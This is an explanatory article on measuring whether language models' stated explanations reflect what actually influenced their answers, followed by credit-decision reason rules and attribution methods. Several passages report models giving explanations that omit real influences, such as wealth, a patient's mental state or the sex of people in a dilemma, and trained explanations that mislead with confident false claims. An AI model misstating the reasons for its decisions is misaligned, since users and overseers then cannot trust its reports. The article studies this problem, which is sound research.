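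Their method measures the effect of a concept $C_m$ by how far the probabilities of the answers $Y$ move when its value changes from $c$ to some other value $c'$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_m = \operatorname*{average}_{c'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For the swap in the nursing example it is about 0.42. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, for the original and the edited questions, that present the concept as an influence. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation across concepts between the measured effect and the explanation-implied effect. The divergence has no sign, so a model can score well even if its explanations are wrong about the direction of every effect.

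Matton and colleagues took 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They used GPT-4o to find the concepts and edit the questions, and collected 50 answers to each version. The ranges are 90 percent credible intervals.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
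| Medical | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined and gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64, by far the largest of the three concepts, but no explanation mentioned it. Matton and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, which makes models avoid judgements about social groups. On a medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it and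 always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

Claude's score of 0.45 on the bake sale question is hard to interpret because all three concepts had an effect of 0.03, which left almost nothing for the explanations to get right or wrong. A correlation depends only on differences between the effects, even when those differences are negligible. The statistical model also uses data from other questions, so it can produce a moderate score for a question that provides little evidence.

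### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

A simpler test, which Pepa Atanasova and others proposed in 2023, inserts a random word into the prompt. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out that a model could pass every time by repeating the whole prompt as its explanation. They proposed a correlation instead:

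$$\mathrm{CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(I, M), \qquad I = \tfrac12 \sum_y \bigl|P(y \mid x') - P(y \mid x)\bigr|$$

$I$ is the total shift in the probabilities of the answers $y$ when the prompt changes from $x$ to $x'$, and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise. A model that always repeats the prompt no longer gets any credit, because it mentions uninfluential words as often as influential ones.

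The two tests can give opposite impressions. When Llama 2 70B answered common-sense questions and then explained its answers, its explanations left out 24 percent of the inserted words that had changed the answer, the best result on any of the three datasets. But its correlation was 0.08, the worst of the three, because most of its explanations mentioned the inserted word whether or not it had affected the answer. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its explanations left out 29 percent of the influential words, and the correlation was 0.41.

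The correlation is also flawed because it depends on how often insertions change the answer, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) describe in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*. Suppose explanations mention 80 percent of the words that change the answer and 20 percent of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation between mentions and changed answers is 0.60. If only 1.4 percent do, as happened with Qwen2.5 72B on one dataset, it is 0.17. The explanations are equally good in both cases, so correlations from different datasets aren't comparable. When few insertions change the answer, the correlation also favours short explanations, because most of the words mentioned had no effect.

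For their replacement measure, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of several lengths and test how well the words mentioned in them separate influential words from those with little effect. The measure doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are. Across 75 models from 13 families, including older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, larger models did better within each family. But a model has little reason to hide the influence of a random adjective in a common-sense question. Siegel and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold where the real reason is one that people would disapprove of.

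### Decision weights that researchers put there

All these tests have to estimate what influenced the model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead trained the influences into the models. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of the same kind, such as two condos or two refrigerators, that differ in five attributes. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights.

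The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their later choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models then stated how heavily they weighted each attribute.

| Correlation between stated weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
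| After extra training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out guessing from common sense. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because they made no choices in the conversations where they reported the weights. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also report that the extra training improved the models' descriptions of preferences they already had.

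A reader can use these weights to calculate the effect of a better or worse attribute, but only if the model really adds up weighted attributes. Some models do so without special training. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) fitted a weighted sum to the scores that Gemini 2.0 gave job candidates, and the sum explained 90 percent of the variation in the scores. A mismatch between a candidate's skills and the job lowered the score by 0.7 points if the skills were very different and by 0.3 if they were close.

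Training on reports could teach a model to recite labels instead of describing its current behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B by varying the share of training labels that matched the model's current behaviour. The model's explanations followed that behaviour when at least 70 percent of the labels matched it, but their accuracy fell sharply when 60 percent or fewer did.

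### Why measured effects are estimates too

An explanation can get a bad score because the measured effect is wrong. If noise alone accounts for half of the variance in the measured effects, even explanations that match the true effects perfectly have an expected correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured ones.

Random sampling of a model's answers is one source of noise. In the loan example, approvals rose from 40 to 45 out of 100 runs when the missed payment was removed. The standard error of that difference is 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Measures that ignore the direction of a change, such as the total shift in probabilities, also turn noise into apparent effects. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and each version of the question is asked 50 times, a factor with no effect shows an average shift of 8 points. Reading the probabilities directly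 from the network avoids this problem, but companies don't always make them available.

Edits can also change more than the researcher intended. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts and tests possible causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function for random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. That edit changed only the names, but many edits alter several things at once, and Karvonen and colleagues filter those out. They also count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is 15 points or less. With 30 answers per prompt, the standard error of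 a difference can reach 13 points, so the wide gap between the thresholds prevents most mistakes.

The hardest problem is that factors imply one another. If a loan application lists the applicant's salary and their job as a surgeon, deleting the salary may barely change the answer, because the job also indicates a high salary. The measured effect of salary is then close to zero, even though salary matters a great deal to the answer. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in such cases and suggest editing several concepts together.

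Regression over many varied prompts doesn't fully isolate each feature's effect. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measured what makes a model prefer one item to another both by how often items with a feature win and by regression. The results differed, partly because regression can shift weight from one feature to another that usually accompanies it.

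### Effects of individual reasoning steps

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each step can influence later ones. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present AttriCoT, a method for estimating these influences. It splits the prompt and the reasoning into units such as sentences, removes units, and records the log probability that the model assigns to each later unit as originally written. Then it fits a linear model for every unit $t$:

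$$\log P(\text{unit } t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{u < t} \beta_{u,t}\, I_u$$

where $I_u$ is 1 if the earlier unit $u$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient $\beta_{u,t}$ is the estimated effect of unit $u$ on unit $t$. One run for each removal covers all the later units at once.

By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time. The regression then adds no information, because without its optional penalty on large coefficients, each coefficient equals the drop in log probability when that unit is removed. Regression can give different results from one-at-a-time removal only if some runs remove several units.

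Suppose two steps state the same intermediate result, and the log probability of the answer falls by 2 only if both are missing. Removing one step at a time gives each an effect of 0. A regression on all four combinations of present and missing steps gives each a coefficient of 1. Neither pair of numbers fully describes the situation, but the regression at least shows that the steps affect the answer's probability.

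Wei and colleagues tested the methods by removing the highest-ranked units, up to a fifth of them, and measuring how far the log probability fell. The table shows the results on school mathematics problems, where higher is better. The first three models had been trained to reason using the outputs of a DeepSeek model.

| Method | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
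| AttriCoT, one unit at a time | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| AttriCoT, with pairs added | 232 | 219 | 140 | 168 |
| Thought Anchors | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| The model's own ranking | 107 | 118 | 61 | 67 |

Adding pairs doubled the number of runs and improved the results by less than 1 percent. Interactions between steps could still be common, because with 50 units AttriCoT samples only 50 of the 1,225 pairs and so will miss most pairs of redundant steps.

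Thought Anchors, an earlier method, also hides one sentence at a time but measures the change in the probabilities of all possible words, not just the words the model wrote. Part of AttriCoT's lead may come from the test, which scores methods on the same log probability that AttriCoT estimates. The last row, the most relevant to stated reasons, shows what happened when Wei and colleagues asked each model to rank the units that had influenced its reasoning. With the better of two prompts, the models' rankings scored only 40 to 54 percent of what AttriCoT scored. These are small open models, and larger ones may rank the influences on their reasoning more accurately.

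AttriCoT keeps the later steps fixed when it removes an earlier one, so its coefficients measure direct effects and miss any change the removal would have caused in the later steps. Having the model rewrite those steps after each removal would give the total effect, but would take much more compute.

### Unfaithful, but still useful for prediction

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that models' explanations can be faithful. Models may not be able to examine their own workings, asking for an explanation can change the answer, and models tend to produce agreeable or invented justifications. Siegel and colleagues describe tests of eight models on realistic hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, which found influences that the models didn't mention. These included familiar influences, such as gender, race and religion, and new ones, such as fluency in Spanish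 and the formality of the writing.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead give other language models the counterfactual simulation task that earlier studies set for people. Each observer predicts the model's answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

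$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, a rise from 70 to 80 percent scores one third. The similar questions are real cases that differ from the original in one or two features. They come from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Mayne and colleagues argue that changing one factor at a time, as most earlier tests did, misses interactions between factors.

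Explanations helped observers predict the answers of all 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. They averaged 43 percent on diabetes and 6 percent on moral dilemmas. No explanation could score 100 percent, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even an observer who knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer to every question would score 78 percent, while its explanations scored 36 percent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison with both human and model observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

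Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. Misleading explanations weren't concentrated on sensitive characteristics. In predictions of income, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did.

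Any advantage that language models gain from self-knowledge appears to be small. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations of the same answer by models from other families. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The two results aren't strictly contradictory, since the first concerns explanations from models without this training and the second concerns yes-or-no predictions after it.

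Training models to explain themselves has had mixed results so far. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for mentioning a factor exactly when it changed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations that CHIVE produced. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled strong observers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools that read the network's internal activity did not improve on the predictions about Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B that Claude Opus 4.8 made from the conversation alone.

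The evidence shows that explanations help with prediction, but this doesn't make them reliable about any particular factor. An explanation can improve predictions by describing how a model uses income and education while leaving out that it also uses sex, and this omission would barely affect an average over thousands of questions. Someone who wants to know whether one factor changed an answer should therefore edit that factor and run the model again. A complete CHIVE investigation, which includes 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about one to two dollars.

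## Reasons given in lending and banking

US lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for refusing them credit, but they don't have to say what would change the decision. EU law doesn't require that either, though it comes closer. Lenders therefore have some freedom in how they turn a model's output into reasons, and the method they choose can change which reason comes first.

### How US lenders choose the reasons

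The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the agency responsible for the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. But the lender can name a factor without giving its direction, such as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

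Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two ways to choose reasons from a scorecard:

- **Near-cutoff method:** Name the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.
- **All-applicants method:** Name the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for everyone who applied.

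Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

The two methods can produce different main reasons. Suppose the passing score is 90 and an applicant scores 75. Applicants near the passing score average 92 points, and all applicants average 116.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall from applicants near the cutoff | Shortfall from all applicants | Points the applicant could realistically gain |
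|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 5 | **20** | 4, by missing no payments for a year |
| Credit card debt | 25 | 2 | 7 | **18**, by paying off one card |
| Length of credit history | 20 | **10** | 14 | 2, by waiting a year |

The main reason is the length of credit history under the near-cutoff method and payment history under the all-applicants method. Both methods rank credit card debt last, but paying off a card is the only one of the three changes that would get this applicant the loan.

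Computation error can't explain the disagreement. Because a scorecard is additive, each shortfall equals the factor's exact SHAP value with the sign reversed when the comparison group is the reference. It also equals the amount the score would rise if that factor were raised to the group's average. But this applicant can't lengthen their credit history at will, and raising it to the near-cutoff average would still leave the score at 85.

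The all-applicants method has another weakness if the lender refuses most people. Suppose the average applicant scores 80, the passing score is 90, and someone who scores 85 is above average on every factor. The lender then has no shortfall to give as a reason for refusing this person. The near-cutoff method always finds at least one shortfall, because a refused applicant's total is below the near-cutoff group's average total.

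A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method to produce them. SHAP with near-cutoff applicants as the reference is a natural extension of the near-cutoff method, since both give the same reasons when the model is a scorecard. The commentary doesn't specify what counts as "substantially similar" for a network whose inputs interact.

Computation error matters more here than when predicting the effect of a change, because the notice has to be accurate and a noisy estimate could put the wrong factor on it. Exact values would remove that risk, but they would still depend on the reference group.

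### Which federal guidance is still in force

The CFPB published two circulars on credit denials based on complex algorithms and withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Circular 2022-03 barred lenders from using such algorithms if they then couldn't give specific and accurate reasons for a denial, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). Circular 2023-03 warned lenders that they often couldn't rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains.

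The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once because its policy is now generally not to issue guidance. The agency didn't dispute what the documents said and may reinstate some of them. It has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three main changes, which concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programs, not the reasons for a refusal.

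Liput (2026) contradicts this in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reporting that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" about complex algorithms on May 5, 2026. No other source appears to mention it, and the description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so the number and date may be mistakes. A month earlier, Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* listed only one circular as still active, and it was about credit card rewards.

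States can add their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant could then spot a wrong income figure, but couldn't learn from a list of data how much that figure mattered or how a higher income would affect the decision.

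### Explanation tools tested on credit models

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test tools for explaining credit models. They published the results in 2022 and updated them in 2023. They used credit bureau records to build logistic regressions, boosted trees, neural networks and other models that predict serious delinquency on credit cards. The tools included products from seven companies, among them Zest AI, H2O.ai and Fiddler, and open-source software such as SHAP and LIME.

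For refusals, the researchers examined whether the tools identified factors that drove the prediction, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results could help applicants. For the first question, they changed the factors a tool had listed and compared the change in predicted risk with the change from altering randomly chosen factors. Some tools clearly did better than random selection, but no tool was best on every test, and the tools didn't always list the same factors for the same applicant.

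Their test changes factors and measures the effects directly, so it is more relevant to applicants than checking that attributions add up. But random selection is easy to beat when a model has hundreds of inputs and most of them barely matter for a given person. If the scorecard in the example also had 50 trivial factors, a tool that named payment history would usually beat random selection but still miss the change that gets the applicant the loan.

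### What EU law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. On February 27, 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-203/22) that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in terms she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

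The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender can calculate this effect by rerunning the model with the changed data. The court presented this as one acceptable explanation, not a requirement. It did not address whether related data should change too, so a lender could hold savings fixed when describing the effect of a higher income.

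Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

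Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind, including those on classification, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but the right it grants is hard to use before the classification rules apply.

Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires a lender's reasons to match the effects of changing the inputs. An accurate attribution might count as a description of a decision's "main elements", even if the applicant can't use it to work out what to change.

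### Choosing the reference to suit the applicant

Counterfactual SHAP is meant to make attributions more useful to people who want a different decision. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) compare each refused applicant with similar people whom the model would accept. Their tests use the 100 nearest such people as the reference. The SHAP formula stays the same, but each applicant gets a different reference. Someone with a new account and no mortgage is compared with accepted customers in a similar position, rather than with homeowners who have had accounts for decades.

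Suppose the accepted people most similar to the scorecard applicant average 30 points for payment history, 41 for card debt and 21 for length of credit history. The applicant's shortfalls are then 0, 16 and 1 points. Card debt ranks first, which matches what the applicant can usefully change. The ranking depends on which accepted people are nearest and on how the lender measures similarity.

SHAP values alone don't show which way to change an input, so Albini and colleagues add a direction:

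$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[x'_i] - x_i\bigr)$$

Here $x'$ is drawn from the accepted comparison group, and $\tau_i$ is +1 if the applicant should increase input $i$ and −1 if they should decrease it. However, the average can be misleading when a change in either direction would lead to approval. If the model refuses someone at 0 and accepts people at −1 and +1 in equal numbers, the average is 0 and the method suggests no change.

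On three public datasets, counterfactual SHAP did better than other versions of SHAP at suggesting changes that would overturn a decision. Albini and colleagues developed both the method and the measure of success, so independent tests would be more convincing. Their models were collections of decision trees, for which software can compute SHAP values exactly, so the improvement came from changing the reference rather than from reducing computation error.

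Choosing a better reference case doesn't turn the scores into effects. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with six yes-or-no inputs. It can be read as a lending rule that refuses an applicant who has problem 1 together with either problem 2 or both problems 3 and 4. The applicant has all four problems, and the comparison case has none of them. A fifth input also differs between the two but plays no part in the rule.

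| Input | Shapley value | Share of the changes in the comparison case | Does changing it alone overturn the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 7/12 | 1/5 | Yes |
| Problem 2 | 3/12 | 1/5 | No |
| Problem 3 | 1/12 | 1/5 | No |
| Problem 4 | 1/12 | 1/5 | No |
| Fifth input | 0 | 1/5 | No |

The Shapley values at least rank the decisive problem first and give the irrelevant input a score of zero. The paper proves that the two kinds of score are identical under certain conditions, which include changing as few inputs as possible in the comparison case. Even then, two changes that work only when made together each get a score of ½, like the two guarantors earlier.

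### Advice that changes the score but not the borrower

Recourse advice can recommend a larger raise than necessary if it ignores the savings that would follow, as Karimi and colleagues showed. It can also recommend actions that raise a credit score without making the borrower more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts.

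They model a lender that scores people with a linear function $w^\top x$ and recommends the action $a$ with the best balance of a higher score and a lower cost:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \Bigl\{ w^\top\bigl(x + G_x^\top a\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\,a^\top C a \Bigr\} = \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1}G_x w$$

The matrix $G_x$ describes how an action changes the inputs, including those that respond indirectly. $C$ contains the costs, and a larger $\kappa$ makes people act more. The matrix $G_y$ describes how the same action changes the real outcome. The advice is pure gaming if following it raises the score but not the outcome.

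The lender then retrains the model on people who followed the advice, which changes the advice, and the cycle repeats. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, one that retraining would not change.

Suppose the only input is the number of credit cards, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Reliable borrowers tend to have more cards, so the model starts with a weight of 1, but opening a card doesn't make anyone more reliable. With $\kappa = 2$ and a cost of $a^2$, the lender advises everyone to increase this input by one unit. Scores rise by 1, but repayment stays the same. After the first retraining, the best weight is ½. After many rounds, it settles at about 0.68, so the model relies less on the number of cards than it did at first.

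That result depends on the model having no constant term. The formula for $a^*$ doesn't include $x$, so everyone gets the same advice and everyone's inputs move by the same amount. With a constant term, retraining to minimise squared error would keep the weight at 1 and subtract 1 from every score. People who followed the advice would return to their original scores, and anyone who hadn't would score a point lower than before. The advice would still be useless, but retraining wouldn't make the model rely any less on an input that people can game.

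Avasarala and colleagues tested their approach on simulated loan applications and on data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The advantage of the stable model over one that ignored people's responses grew as $\kappa$ rose. On the simulated data, complete retraining did not converge when $\kappa$ was 5, 10 or 15. Their proofs guarantee convergence only when $\kappa$ is below about 0.00000001, so the guarantee has little practical value here.

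In one setting, savings were too difficult to change directly, but they still changed substantially because people changed other inputs that affect them. A raise has the same indirect effect in the earlier credit example. The Taiwanese test doesn't show whether real borrowers would repay more, because its outcomes were scores from a logistic regression and its causal links were estimates based on an assumed graph.

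### Dividing a change between two forecasts

Banks also have to explain why a forecast has changed. In the United States, large banks project their losses for the Federal Reserve's stress tests, and an accounting standard requires lenders to estimate future credit losses. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how analysts usually compare two such forecasts. They start with the old inputs, replace them one at a time with the new values, and rerun the system after each replacement. The resulting changes in the forecast always add up to the total difference, but the amount attributed to each input depends on the order of replacement.

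For example, suppose expected losses are the default rate times the amount lent. If the rate rises from 2 to 3 percent and lending rises from \$100 million to \$120 million, expected losses rise from \$2 million to \$3.6 million.

| Method | Default rate | Amount lent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the rate first | \$1.0m | \$0.6m | \$1.6m |
| Replace the amount first | \$1.2m | \$0.4m | \$1.6m |
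| Average over both orders (Shapley) | \$1.1m | \$0.5m | \$1.6m |
| Effect of undoing each change alone | \$1.2m | \$0.6m | \$1.8m |

Attributions suit this task better than explaining a refusal to an applicant, because the old forecast is an obvious reference and managers want a breakdown that adds up to the total. But a manager who asks how much lower the forecast would be if the default rate hadn't risen needs the last row rather than the Shapley value.

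Exact Shapley values for $k$ inputs take up to $2^k - 2$ extra runs of the forecasting system. That is 30 runs for five broad groups of inputs, such as the loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the models, but more than a million for 20 separate inputs. Mei and Lin also describe a version that keeps the members of each group together in every ordering of the inputs. With 20 inputs in five groups of four, it needs at most 1,150 extra runs. It needs fewer runs because it defines the values differently, so its results generally differ from ordinary Shapley values even though both are exact.

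Sampling random orders also reduces computation. The contributions add up to the total even if the analyst samples only a few orders, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual contributions are accurate. Mei and Lin recommend reporting a standard error for each contribution.

A model may not run on some combinations of old and new inputs, for instance if a new model needs data that the old loan file doesn't contain. Other combinations run but make little economic sense. Banks also often sort quantities such as loan balances into bands, which is a problem for integrated gradients because it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The paper compares the methods only in theory and reports no results from actual forecasts, so it does not show how much the choice of method would change a bank's figures.

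### What the public record can show

Refusal notices go to individual applicants, so outsiders see few of them. Mortgages are a partial exception because many US lenders must report coded reasons for each refusal, and much of this data is public. Researchers can use it to study which reasons lenders give and to whom. Complaints used to provide more detail, but in August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own descriptions of what happened, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

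None of these records can show whether the stated reasons were correct. Checking them requires the model, the applicant's data and the reference group, which lenders generally keep confidential. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to tell applicants which method they used to choose the reasons. Lenders also don't usually publish how many samples their software takes or how often a second run would put a different reason first, so outsiders can't estimate how many notices contain the wrong reason because of computation error.

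A bank examiner with access to the model could check the reasons given for a sample of refusals. The examiner could recompute the reasons exactly or with many more samples, repeat this with both of the commentary's comparison groups, and then change each named factor to see whether the decision changes. No lender or regulator appears to have published such a check for a credit model in use.
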